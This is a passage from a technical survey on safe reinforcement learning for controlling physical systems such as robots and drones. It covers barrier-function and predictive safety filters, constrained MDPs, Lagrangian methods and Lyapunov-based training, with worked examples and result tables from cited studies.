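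*Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Quartz, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that needs no initial stabilizing controller. The algorithm runs ordinary reinforcement learning and, whenever the state comes close to the target, collects data for a local linear model x⁺ = Ax + Bu. Near the target, it first applies zero input and estimates A by least squares, then applies nonzero inputs and estimates B. It computes the optimal linear gain from A and B, and the training loss pulls the policy's slope at the target towards that gain. A final correction makes the policy's output zero at the target.

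For the noiseless plant x⁺ = 1.1x + u, two steps are enough to identify A, the coefficient of x, and B, the coefficient of u. Zero input takes the state from 0.1 to 0.11, which gives A = 1.1. An input of −0.05 then takes it to 0.071, which gives B = 1. With noise or nonlinear dynamics, the algorithm needs many more measurements, and under zero input this plant's state grows tenfold in about 24 steps.

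The plant can fail early in learning because the policy has no safety guarantee while it explores away from the target, and applying zero input near the target does not stop an unstable plant from drifting away. The algorithm ends an episode with a penalty when the state leaves the permitted region. In simulation, this only requires a restart, but on hardware a robot could fall.

Quartz and colleagues worked only in simulation, where their method stabilized several plants that kept oscillating around the target under standard algorithms. They used a solver to verify that the policies were stable after training, so the proof covers only the final controllers. An engineer could use such a controller as the safe starting point for exploration on the real machine if the simulator is accurate enough for the controller to be safe there too.

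## Correcting unsafe actions at run time

The exploration methods described so far choose in advance which policies or trial settings are safe to run. A safety filter works at run time, between the controller and the plant, and checks each action the learner proposes against a safety condition. If the action fails, the filter applies the nearest action that passes. The guarantee depends only on the actions that reach the plant, so the filter works with any learning algorithm. The guarantee also covers exploration noise, as long as the noise is added before the check.

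Everything then depends on the safety condition. It has to take the future into account, because an allowed state can already be beyond rescue.

### Control barrier functions

The barrier condition from the first section, h(x⁺) ≤ (1 − η)h(x), keeps the state in the safe set, where h is at most 0. With a fixed controller, this condition either holds or fails. A filter can choose the input, so it needs only one input that works. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every safe state, some input within the plant's limits satisfies

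h(f(x, u)) ≤ (1 − η)h(x).

Given a proposed input û, the filter solves

minimize ‖u − û‖² subject to h(f(x, u)) ≤ (1 − η)h(x).

Suppose a robot moves along a line with x⁺ = x + 0.1u and must keep x at or below 1. Take h(x) = x − 1 and η = 0.2, so the distance to the limit may shrink by at most 20 per cent per step. The condition is x + 0.1u − 1 ≤ 0.8(x − 1), which simplifies to u ≤ 2(1 − x). At x = 0.9, a proposed u = 1 is reduced to 0.2, and the robot moves to 0.92. A proposed u = 0.1 passes unchanged. If the learner keeps proposing 1, the distance shrinks from 0.1 to 0.08 to 0.064 and never reaches zero.

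In continuous time, the filter's problem becomes a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Many plants have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the input enters linearly. By the chain rule, h then changes at the rate ∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u), and the safety condition requires this rate to be at most −αh(x). That is a linear inequality aᵀu ≤ b, with

a = g(x)ᵀ∇h(x) and b = −αh(x) − ∇h(x)ᵀf(x).

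With a single constraint the solution has a closed form:

u = û − max(0, aᵀû − b)·a/‖a‖².

The filter subtracts just enough of a to reach the boundary of the allowed inputs. If the robot moves in a plane and proposes the velocity (1, 0.5) at x = 0.9, then with α = 2 the filter returns (0.2, 0.5). It slows the motion towards the wall and does not change the motion along it. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that in discrete time the problem can be nonconvex unless the dynamics and the barrier have a suitable form.

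Engineers therefore often use the continuous-time condition even though the controller acts in steps, which can let the system slightly leave the safe set. For example, a robot that must stay inside a circle of radius 1 may move along the tangent when it is on the edge, because h does not change at that instant. After a time step of 0.1 at unit speed, it is 1.005 from the centre. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) prove in *CBF-RL* that, for a robot whose control input is its velocity, the violation stays bounded under mild conditions and disappears as the time step goes to zero.

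### Projecting each action onto a Lyapunov condition

The same construction can enforce stability. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies*, give the network a last layer that projects its output onto the set of actions that make a Lyapunov function fall fast enough. Their plants have the form

ẋ = Ax + Bu + Gw,

where w is an unknown disturbance that can also stand for nonlinearity and model error. In the simplest case, ‖w‖ is at most ‖Cx‖ for a known matrix C. Before training, a semidefinite program finds a linear controller u = Kx and a function V(x) = xᵀPx that falls at the rate αV or faster, whatever w does. The layer then allows every action that achieves the same rate:

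2xᵀPBu ≤ −xᵀ(2PA + αP)x − 2‖GᵀPx‖‖Cx‖.

The last term is the most that the disturbance can add to the rate of change of V. At least one action always satisfies the inequality, because Kx does. The inequality is linear in u, so the projection has the same closed form as the barrier filter, and a single ReLU can compute it. If the bound on w also depends on u, the layer needs a numerical solver.

For example, if |x| must shrink by at least 10 per cent per step in the scalar system x⁺ = 1.1x + u, the allowed inputs at x = 1 run from −2 to −0.2. Correcting to the nearest allowed input changes a proposed 0.5 to −0.2. If the coefficient 1.1 could be off by 0.1 either way, the range would narrow to −1.9 to −0.3.

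The layer is differentiable almost everywhere, so gradient descent can train the network through it. The layer leaves the gradient unchanged when it accepts the proposal, but when it corrects the proposal, it removes the gradient's component along the direction of the correction.

Donti and colleagues tested the layer on five simulated plants, each with a random disturbance and with one chosen to do the most damage. The table gives the average quadratic cost over 50 episodes for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO), the robust linear controller that supplies P, and PPO with the projection layer.

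| Plant | Disturbance | PPO | Robust linear | PPO with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, w bounded by the state | Ordinary | 21 | 253 | 33 |
| | Worst case | Unstable | 1,009 | 2,321 |
| Random, w bounded by state and input | Ordinary | 82 | 199 | 80 |
| | Worst case | Unstable | 1,900 | 1,669 |
| Pole on a cart | Ordinary | 7.2 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| | Worst case | 172.1 | 42.2 | 16.3 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | Ordinary | 7.7 | 13.8 | 8.3 |
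| | Worst case | 137.6 | 64.8 | 26.5 |
| Small power grid | Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| | Worst case | Unstable | 0.99 | 8.91 |

The projected policy beat the linear controller on all five plants under ordinary disturbances and stayed stable under the worst ones, both during and after training. But a stable policy can still have a high cost. On the power grid, the projected policy's worst-case cost was nine times that of the linear controller.

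Projecting weights, as in the third section, certifies the controller at every state at once, so it has to replace the neurons with sector bounds. Projecting actions constrains the controller only at the current state, where the network's output is a number. The network can therefore have any architecture, and its weights can change at any step, because the projection makes every version lower the same V. However, the projection has to stay in the loop after training, and it needs a measurement of the whole state. A fixed V also rules out any behaviour that must raise V for a while, such as swinging a pendulum back and forth to lift it. The set of allowed actions ignores input limits, so the proof assumes that the motors can deliver any action the layer outputs.

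### Predictive filters and backup controllers

A good barrier function is hard to find for a nonlinear plant. A predictive safety filter needs only a small safe set, such as the neighbourhood of a resting state, and a controller that keeps the plant there. It accepts an action only if a plan exists that leads from the next state back to this set without breaking a constraint on the way. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) describe the method in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*. At each step, the filter searches for N inputs u₀, …, u_N₋₁ that

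minimize ‖u₀ − û‖²

subject to three requirements: the predicted states follow the plant model, every state and input stays within its limits, and the last state lies in the small safe set. The filter applies u₀ and discards the rest of the plan, then plans again at the next step.

If the model is exact, a safe plan at one step guarantees that one exists at the next. After the filter applies the first input, the remaining N − 1 inputs still lead to the safe set, where the local controller can supply one more. If the solver fails at some step, the filter can carry out the rest of its last plan.

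The plant x⁺ = 1.1x + u with |u| ≤ 1 illustrates the effect of the horizon N. It can recover only from |x| < 10. Suppose the small safe set is |x| ≤ 5, the state is x = 7 and the learner proposes u = 1, which leads to 8.7. Applying u = −1 from there takes 15 more steps to reach the safe set. A filter with N = 10 therefore reduces the input to 0.18, while one with N = 20 leaves it unchanged. A longer horizon enlarges the region in which the learner can move freely, without anyone having to compute that region.

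A simpler version, which Schoellig and colleagues call model predictive shielding, simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed backup controller, rather than searching for a plan. If the simulation reaches the safe set, the action goes ahead, and otherwise the backup controller takes over. The learner is therefore limited to states from which the backup can recover. In the example, a backup that used only half the available input could recover only from |x| below 5, half the distance that full correction allows.

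Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set in advance by working backwards from the states that violate a constraint. The result can serve as a barrier function, but the computation is practical only for plants with few state variables.

### Actuator limits and empty sets of actions

A function that describes the constraint correctly may still be an invalid barrier function if the actuators are too weak. Suppose the constraint for x⁺ = 1.1x + u is |x| ≤ 20 and the designer uses h(x) = |x| − 20 with η = 0.2. For positive x, the filter then allows u ≤ 4 − 0.3x. At x = 12 it lets the learner push outwards with u = 0.4, although no available input can stop the state from eventually violating the constraint. No admissible action exists beyond x = 16.7, where the condition requires more than the available input.

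With h(x) = |x| − 10, the limit becomes u ≤ 2 − 0.3x, which the actuator can satisfy at every state up to 10. One way to prove this for a region is to find a single controller that respects the input limits and satisfies the barrier condition throughout it. In the example, u = −x clipped to the input limits is such a controller. Li and colleagues point out that their verifier, α,β-CROWN, can check barrier conditions over a region just as it checks Lyapunov conditions.

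Even with a valid barrier, a strong push can put a robot in a state where it cannot avoid violating the constraints. The filter's optimization problem then has no solution, and the definition of a filter doesn't specify what to do. A common remedy is to relax the constraints by an amount ε ≥ 0 and add a penalty λ₁ε + λ₂ε² to the objective. Schoellig and colleagues note that for convex problems, a large enough λ₁ leaves the solution unchanged whenever the original constraints can be met, so violations occur only when they are unavoidable.

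Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, build the same idea into a learned filter that needs no model of the plant. A network Q(x, u) estimates the worst harm that will follow from taking action u in state x and acting as safely as possible afterwards. Harm is a number that is positive when a constraint is violated and grows with the severity. A second network, the filter, learns to output an action u that minimizes

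‖u − û‖² + λ·max(0, Q(x, u) + δ),

where δ is a safety margin. If some action is safe, a large λ pushes the filter towards the nearest safe one. If none is, the second term is positive for every action, and the filter favours the action with the least predicted harm. Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact minimizer comes within D²/λ of the least harm, where D is the diameter of the set of actions.

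Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep its body away from a person. While walking, the robot stayed safe in 99.95 per cent of cases and kept 97 per cent of the reward that the unfiltered policy earned. After a hard push, it gave up its balance and fell away from the person, although the reward included no term for this. They also demonstrated the policies on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, but only qualitatively. The filter has no proof of safety because Q is a learned estimate.

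Sometimes a safe action exists but brings the robot no closer to its goal. If a robot heads straight for a round obstacle, the filter removes all motion towards the obstacle, so the robot stops in front of it and never reaches the goal. Kushwaha and Biron list such deadlocks, along with cases where no safe action exists, as the open problems of barrier filters.

### Errors in the model

Suppose an unknown disturbance w of at most 0.01 acts on the position in the first example, so that x⁺ = x + 0.1u + w. If the filter ignores w, a learner that always pushes towards the limit can end up 0.05 beyond it, five times the size of the disturbance. The violation grows no further, because beyond the limit the condition u ≤ 2(1 − x) forces the input to be negative. The filter can prevent the violation by requiring the condition to hold for the worst w, which tightens it to u ≤ 2(1 − x) − 0.1. At x =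 0.9, the learner may then use an input of at most 0.1 instead of 0.2. The bound on w can come from a Gaussian process, as in the last section.

Predictive filters are more fragile because their plans can reach the safe set with no margin. In the example with N = 10, the filter reduced the input so that the plan ended exactly at 5. An error of 0.01 in the next state grows by 10 per cent per step to 0.024 by the end of the plan, so the old plan misses the set. The robust version predicts a set of possible states instead of a single trajectory and requires the whole set to satisfy the constraints.

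Errors can still exceed the assumed bound. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem with relaxed constraints. This problem always has a solution, which steers the state back towards the region where the original filter works.

### How corrections distort learning

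At x = 0.9, the filter in the first example turns proposals of 0.3, 1 and 5 into the same action, 0.2, so all three lead to the same next state and reward. If the best action is 0.1 and the policy currently proposes 1, a slightly smaller proposal still becomes 0.2, and the learner gets no sign that it should propose less. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. It affects only the direction in which the filter corrects. If the filter corrects only the first component of the proposal (1, 0.5), the learner can still improve the second.

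The effect depends on whether the learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment or part of the policy. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the future reward of each action, and adjust the policy in the direction that increases this estimate. If the filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic gives the same estimate for all proposals that lead to the same corrected action. If the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm differentiates through the projection, and the derivative in the direction of the correction is exactly zero.

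Markgraf and colleagues prove that both choices have the same optimal value, and that for some algorithms with random policies, such as A2C, even the individual updates are identical. The choices differ when the policy is deterministic. They trained the algorithm TD3 on four simulated tasks, with seven runs each. Treating the filter as part of the environment worked clearly better for balancing a drone, managing a building's energy and steering around obstacles, while the two choices performed similarly on a pendulum. Several runs never converged with the filter inside the policy. An imperfect critic probably helps when the filter is part of the environment, because the critic's estimate is rarely as flat as the true value.

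The usual remedy is to subtract w‖û − u‖² from the reward, where u is the corrected action. In the example with w = 1, the penalty for a proposal of 1 is 0.64, and it shrinks as the proposal approaches 0.2. When the filter is part of the policy, a similar term in the training loss moves the proposal to the edge of the safe set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues also propose a second critic that estimates all future corrections and can move the policy into the interior. It did better where similar actions were good for both safety and performance, while the simple loss term did better in the obstacle task, where the best path runs along the edge. With one of these two additions, putting the filter inside the policy matched or beat using the reward penalty on every task. But a penalty changes what the learner optimizes, and a large one made the pendulum controller considerably worse.

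A safeguard can instead compress the whole range of proposed actions into the safe range, so that different proposals remain different actions, but this also alters proposals that were already safe. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one such mapping, the ray mask, alongside projection, and differentiates the reward through both the simulator and the safeguard.

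Recording the wrong action can also bias training. Algorithms such as PPO assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions, so the gradient estimate is wrong if the training data contain the corrected action instead of the proposed one. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) therefore store the proposed action with the reward and next state that the corrected action produced. Algorithms that can learn from other policies' data can use either action.

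### Training with the filter or adding it afterwards

A policy trained without the filter can keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. The input then jumps back and forth, which engineers call chattering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effect of this with PPO and a predictive filter on a small Crazyflie 2.0 drone. The drone had to follow a figure-of-eight path that extended beyond the area it was allowed to enter. They trained every policy in simulation, then tested each one in five flights on the real drone with the filter on. The highest possible return was 375.

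| Training | Return on the real drone | Rate of change of the input | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 263.5 | 237 | 47.7% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 311.7 | 144 | 14.3% |
| Filter, correction penalty of weight 1 | 316.1 | 200 | 6.3% |
| Filter, correction penalty of weight 10 | 305.5 | 154 | 2.7% |

Training with the filter raised the return by 20 per cent over plain training, but by only 1.4 per cent over training with a penalty for violations, which also gave the smoothest flight. The last column shows the clearest benefit. Violations still occurred with the filter on, partly because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues relaxed the constraints to keep the planning problem solvable and added noise to the simulation. They also set the assumed model error at 0.05, the mean plus three standard deviations, so the filter's proof does not cover the larger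 errors they had measured, which reached 0.13.

In separate simulations where the filter had a more accurate model of the drone, training with the filter reduced the share of steps with a violation from 83 to 0.2 per cent. The learner also reached a return of 200 out of 250 in 2.5 times fewer steps, partly because every episode started from a state for which the filter could find a safe plan. Adding the filter to a policy trained without it lowered the policy's return from 222 to 200, while policies trained with the filter reached up to 214.

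Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter does not reduce the best long-run return a safe policy can achieve. A perfect filter keeps the state in the largest possible safe set and changes an action only if the action would leave that set. Because the filter never alters a safe policy, the best return in the filtered environment is at least that of the best safe policy. It cannot be higher, because every action that reaches the plant is safe. The learner needs no information about the filter, as long as the filter is active during both training and deployment.

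Most practical filters are not perfect in this sense. The barrier filter in the first example changes u = 1 to 0.2 at x = 0.9, even though u = 1 would only bring the robot to the limit, where it could stop. If the reward is highest near the limit, this correction slows the robot down. Setting η = 1 would make the filter perfect here, but it would leave no margin for error.

Oh and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive in circles inside a square wall. One filter simulated a learned backup policy until the car came to rest, which is a safe state. The car never violated a constraint in training with this filter, over five random seeds per task. Its final return matched that of the unfiltered learner on the goal task and was clearly higher on the circling task, where unfiltered exploration often hits the wall. A second filter, which relied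 on a learned estimate of which states are safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. The first filter's result depends on an accurate simulator and on a vehicle that is safe when it stops, and an aircraft in flight has no such resting state.

### Removing the filter

A learner whose actions are corrected by a filter may never find out that an action is dangerous. Yang, Werner and colleagues show the consequence in a simulation where a robot crosses a plane with randomly placed obstacles. The table gives the share of 1,000 test environments in which the robot reached its goal without a collision.

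| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When run without the filter, a policy trained with the filter alone did worse than one that had never had a filter. The remedy is again a reward term that penalizes proposed actions the filter has to correct. This term accounts for most of the success without a filter, since a policy trained with the term alone succeeded 91.9 per cent of the time. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate by less than a percentage point, or by about four points when random disturbances acted on the robot, but it also prevented collisions during training.

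In the drone simulations, removing the filter reduced the return from 213 to 11 when the penalty weight was 0.1. With a weight of 10, the return stayed at 211, but the drone still violated its constraints. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the filter on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise pairs each policy with the same filter in training and in use, so that the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger it. That filter searches for a safe action near the proposed one and switches to a learned fallback policy if the search fails.

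By contrast, Yang, Werner and colleagues trained a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with both the filter and the reward term, then ran it without the filter, because noisy state estimates make a filter unreliable on hardware. The real robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps on which a policy trained without the filter and reward term stumbled. Running the policy without the filter leaves no safety guarantee. Even in training, the barrier for the obstacles treated the robot as a point that can move at any chosen velocity, so it did not account for what the legs could do.

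The drone and humanoid policies all learned in simulation, so these tests show that a policy trained behind a filter can transfer to a real robot, but not that a filter can protect a robot while it learns on hardware. SOOPER, from the last section, did learn on hardware, but it limits only the expected cost.

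## Safety as a penalty or an average constraint

A safety filter checks actions against something such as a barrier function or a backup controller. Many reinforcement learning methods have neither and put safety into the training objective. The designer defines a cost c(x, u) ≥ 0 for unsafe behaviour at each step, such as 1 whenever a robot touches an obstacle, and the algorithm trains the policy to earn reward while keeping the cost low. No filter corrects the policy's actions, so safety depends on what the policy has learned.

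The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In a Markov decision process, the next state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds the cost and a limit d:

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) and J_C(π) are the expected total reward and total cost of a run under the policy π.

### An average hides the bad runs

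Suppose a CMDP limits the average cost to 1, and a policy has a cost of 0 in 99 runs and 100 in one. Its average cost is 1, so it meets the constraint, although it would violate a limit of 1 on each run. A policy with a cost of exactly 1 in every run has the same average, so the two count as equally safe under the CMDP.

The constraint also limits only the expected cost measured from the start of a run. Suppose the costly run is the one in which the robot enters a crowded corridor. The expected cost from inside the corridor is 100, but the constraint still holds because the robot rarely goes there. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore imposes constraints starting from every situation the policy can reach.

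Another option is to limit the probability that a run exceeds its budget, as in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026). If a probability of up to 1 per cent is allowed, the example still passes, and would pass even if the bad run cost a million. Conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst runs, accounts for the size of the excess. For the worst tenth of the runs in the example, it is 10, ten times the limit.

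Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured this quantity for standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. On one task, constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is designed to nearly satisfy the constraint after every update, had an average cost of 19 over all runs but 139 over the worst tenth.

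Even when a proof covers every policy tried during learning, individual runs may still exceed the cost limit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* guarantees, with high probability, that all the policies it runs meet the limit on expected cost. That probability applies to the policies' average costs, not to the cost of any single run.

### A price that reacts too late

The most common way to solve a CMDP is to turn the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ ≥ 0. The result is the Lagrangian:

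L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The algorithm changes the policy to raise L, and after each policy update it replaces λ with max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)), where α is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. λ rises while the cost J_C(π) is above the limit d and falls while it is below. The eigenvalue penalty for dissipative controllers was a simpler version with a fixed weight.

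The Lagrange multiplier rises only after the cost exceeds the limit, so training can violate the constraint before reaching a policy that satisfies it. For example, suppose a policy has one weight θ, an expected reward of 2θ − θ²/2, an expected cost of θ and a limit of 1. The best permitted weight is θ = 1, and a multiplier of λ = 1 keeps it there. Training starts at θ = 1 and λ = 0, and each step adds 0.1(2 − θ − λ) to θ and α(θ − 1) to λ.

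With α = 0.1, the cost climbs to 1.58, stays above the limit for 34 steps, then dips to 0.89 before settling at 1. With α = 0.01, the cost does not oscillate, but it reaches 1.85 and approaches the limit only from above, so every policy after the first breaks the constraint. After 225 steps the cost is still 1.1. This slow approach matters because, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, the convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods rely on a Lagrange multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy.

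Stooke and colleagues recognized the Lagrange multiplier update as integral control, which responds to accumulated error and tends to overshoot. They added terms for the current violation and its rate of change. In the example with α = 0.1, adding the current violation θ − 1 to the multiplier lowers the peak to 1.39 and removes the oscillation, but θ still exceeds its limit of 1.

In their experiments on simulated robots, the extra terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations. However, *Saute RL* (2022) reports that the terms made no significant difference compared with an ordinary Lagrangian method on its own tasks, even after much tuning. Newer variants address the same problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise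 Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a separate multiplier for each state. Because this makes the oscillation worse, it also adds a quadratic penalty that reacts immediately.

The final policy may also miss the limit. Tetteh and Fleming's results for a task in which a simulated robot must reach goals among hazards, again with a limit of 25, show this:

| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
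|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO met the average limit, and its reward was about a ninth of the best. With neural networks, the Lagrangian method is not guaranteed to reach a policy that satisfies the constraint.

### A Lyapunov function for expected cost

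Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wanted every policy during training to meet the limit. Their Lyapunov function L bounds future cost and has nothing to do with returning to a target state. It is never negative, is zero once the run has ended, and satisfies

c(x) + E[L(x⁺)] ≤ L(x) at every state, and L(x₀) ≤ d.

At each state, the step's cost plus the expected value of L at the next state must not exceed the current value of L, so the expected total cost from x₀ cannot exceed L(x₀). This replaces one constraint on the whole run with a separate constraint at each state, which is linear in the action probabilities.

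To construct L, the method starts from a policy that already meets the limit. L(x) is that policy's expected future cost plus an allowance ε for every remaining step. The simplest choice spreads the unused budget evenly:

ε = (d − J_C(π)) / (expected number of steps).

Suppose a robot may hit 5 obstacles per run on average, and its current policy averages 2 hits and 30 steps per run. Then ε is 0.1. At each state, the new policy's expected cost, as measured by L, may exceed the current policy's by up to 0.1. If a shortcut adds 0.5, the new policy can take it with a probability of at most 0.2 and must otherwise act as before. The algorithm finds the best policy within these limits, recomputes L for it and repeats.

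Chow and colleagues prove that if the current policy meets the limit, the next one does too, with an expected reward at least as high. The proof assumes a safe first policy, finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities, exact calculations and a bound on the length of a run. The updates preserve only the limit on expected cost, so they could allow the policy with 99 harmless runs and one with a cost of 100. A proof that the method can reach the best policy also assumes that the first policy is close to it, which is hard to check.

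They tested the method on a grid of 625 squares with obstacles, where 5 per cent of moves went in a random direction. With a known model, the method stayed within the limit and performed well at every obstacle density, while the Lagrangian method began to exceed the limit as obstacles became more common. Two older methods with stricter constraints were also safe, but hardly improved on the starting policy. When neural networks replaced the exact calculations, the proof no longer applied, but in the experiments, once the algorithm had found a safe policy, its later policies were also safe.

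*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to continuous actions by projecting either the weights or each action. It replaced the exact constraints with linear approximations, which the weight projection averages over sampled states. The policy therefore only nearly satisfies the limit, and only if the approximation errors are small. CPO without its line search is a special case of the weight projection.

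In simulated robot navigation with a limit on total collision energy, every method they tested, including their own, ended above the limit. They blamed approximation error, randomness and a very strict limit. A policy trained in simulation then drove a real Fetch robot 500 metres through an office, avoiding people and sometimes stopping when it found no clear path.

### Learning a Lyapunov function beside the policy

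Other methods aim for stability by training a standard Lyapunov function together with the policy and penalizing the policy for actions that fail to lower the function's value. Earlier versions needed fresh data from the current policy, which is wasteful. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) makes it possible to reuse data from older policies.

Old data contain actions that the current policy would not choose, so their function L(x, u) depends on the action as well as the state. For a recorded transition from x to x⁺ under the action u, its rate of change is

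ΔL = (L(x⁺, π(x⁺)) − L(x, u))/Δt,

where π is the current policy. The loss for L penalizes negative values, a nonzero value at the target, and any transition where ΔL is above −μ, a required rate of decrease. Without μ, setting L to zero everywhere would give a perfect score. With μ, the loss cannot reach zero, because L has nowhere lower to go at the target. Gill and Constantiescu therefore train with μ and check the result without it. The policy's own loss gains the term β·max(0, ΔL + μ).

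They tested this on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. The baselines were two standard algorithms, SAC and PPO, and two earlier Lyapunov methods, LAC and POLYC. Over ten random seeds, their version of SAC reached the highest reward in the fewest steps and brought the pendulum closest to upright. Its Lyapunov function violated the decrease condition less often than those of LAC and POLYC, but violations remained. On a simulated drone following a path, their version of PPO reached about the same reward as POLYC from less data, and a slightly higher reward than plain PPO. They report these results as graphs, without a table.

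The method only encourages the decrease condition on sampled transitions, and Gill and Constantiescu say that it lacks theoretical support. Unlike a verifier, it does not prove that the condition holds over a whole region. *MSACL* (2025) takes a similar approach with multi-step sequences and aims for exponential stability.

### A Lyapunov function from a fitted linear model

In *LC-SAC*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) compute the Lyapunov function before training instead of learning it alongside the policy. They use Koopman operator theory, in which a nonlinear system becomes linear when described by enough functions of its state. Here, those functions are the tracking error and several bell-shaped functions of it, collected in a vector z. They fit a linear model z⁺ ≈ Az + Bu by least squares to data from a conventional controller, then obtain the Lyapunov function V = zᵀPz from the optimal linear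 controller for that model.

During training, the model predicts z⁺ for the policy's action in each sampled state, and the violation is max(V(z⁺) − V(z), 0). The algorithm averages the largest quarter of the violations in each batch and penalizes this average with a Lagrange multiplier. Kushwaha and Biron compared it with plain SAC, a version that averages all the violations, and one that adds changes in V to the reward. The table gives the best evaluation reward, with the mean and standard deviation over five seeds.

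| Task | SAC | Worst quarter | All violations | V in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balancing | 106 ± 52 | 110 ± 44 | 132 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |
| Cart-pole, tracking | 113 ± 52 | 116 ± 43 | 141 ± 1 | 137 ± 3 |
| Planar drone, hovering | 124 ± 16 | 113 ± 15 | 116 ± 15 | 67 ± 39 |
| Planar drone, tracking | 196 ± 11 | 181 ± 14 | 189 ± 7 | 46 ± 41 |
| 3D drone, hovering | 166 ± 23 | 151 ± 5 | 146 ± 16 | 12 ± 12 |
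| 3D drone, tracking | 147 ± 10 | 126 ± 7 | 136 ± 14 | 8 ± 2 |

The constrained versions matched or improved on SAC at stabilizing the cart-pole, but their mean reward was 7 to 12 per cent lower for hovering drones, contrary to the claim in the paper's summary that they match or improve on SAC at stabilization. The gains on the cart-pole came mainly from preventing the occasional failed training run. Putting V in the reward worked almost as well on the cart-pole but lost more than 90 per cent of the reward on the 3D drone.

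The stability proof applies only to the fitted model, and only if V decreases at every state, whereas training encourages a decrease only at sampled states. A numerical fix also moves the model further from the real plant. For the cart-pole and the 3D drone, the fitted A had an eigenvalue of magnitude above 1, so Kushwaha and Biron divided the whole matrix by that magnitude. For example, this fix would model the plant x⁺ = 1.1x + u as x⁺ = x + u. A controller that does nothing would then keep V constant in the model and receive no penalty, while the real state grew by 10 per cent per step.

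They also set the required rate of decrease to zero, so the condition only requires that V not increase. They call this asymptotic stability, but a state that never moves also satisfies the condition.

### Stability from a finite number of runs

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, try to derive a guarantee from samples alone. Their goal is mean-square stability, in which the expected value of ‖xₜ‖² goes to zero. They run a policy M times for T steps each and average

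L(xₜ₊₁) − L(xₜ) + α₃m(xₜ)

over all the steps. Here m(x) is ‖x‖² capped at m̄, and L(x) lies between α₁m(x) and α₂m(x). If the average is at most −ε, the theorem states that the loop is stable with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−2M((ε − 2b₁/T^(1−γ))/b₂)²),

where b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)m̄ and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)m̄. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the distribution of states settles down. Longer runs shrink the term subtracted from ε, which allows for the difference between a finite run and long-run behaviour. More runs make an unrepresentative sample less likely. If the fraction inside the square is 0.1, for example, 20 runs give a probability of 33 per cent and 150 runs give 95 per cent.

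The theorem also requires T^(1−γ) ≥ b₁/ε, which contradicts the condition on the average. Along one run, the differences L(xₜ₊₁) − L(xₜ) add up to the last value of L minus the first. Since L lies between 0 and α₂m̄, the average is at least −α₂m̄/T, so ε can be at most α₂m̄/T. But the requirement on T means ε must be at least (α₂ + α₃)m̄/T^(1−γ), which is always larger. The theorem as stated therefore never applies. With the paper's published settings, T would have to be at least 150,000 even for the most favourable γ, but the training runs had 250 steps.

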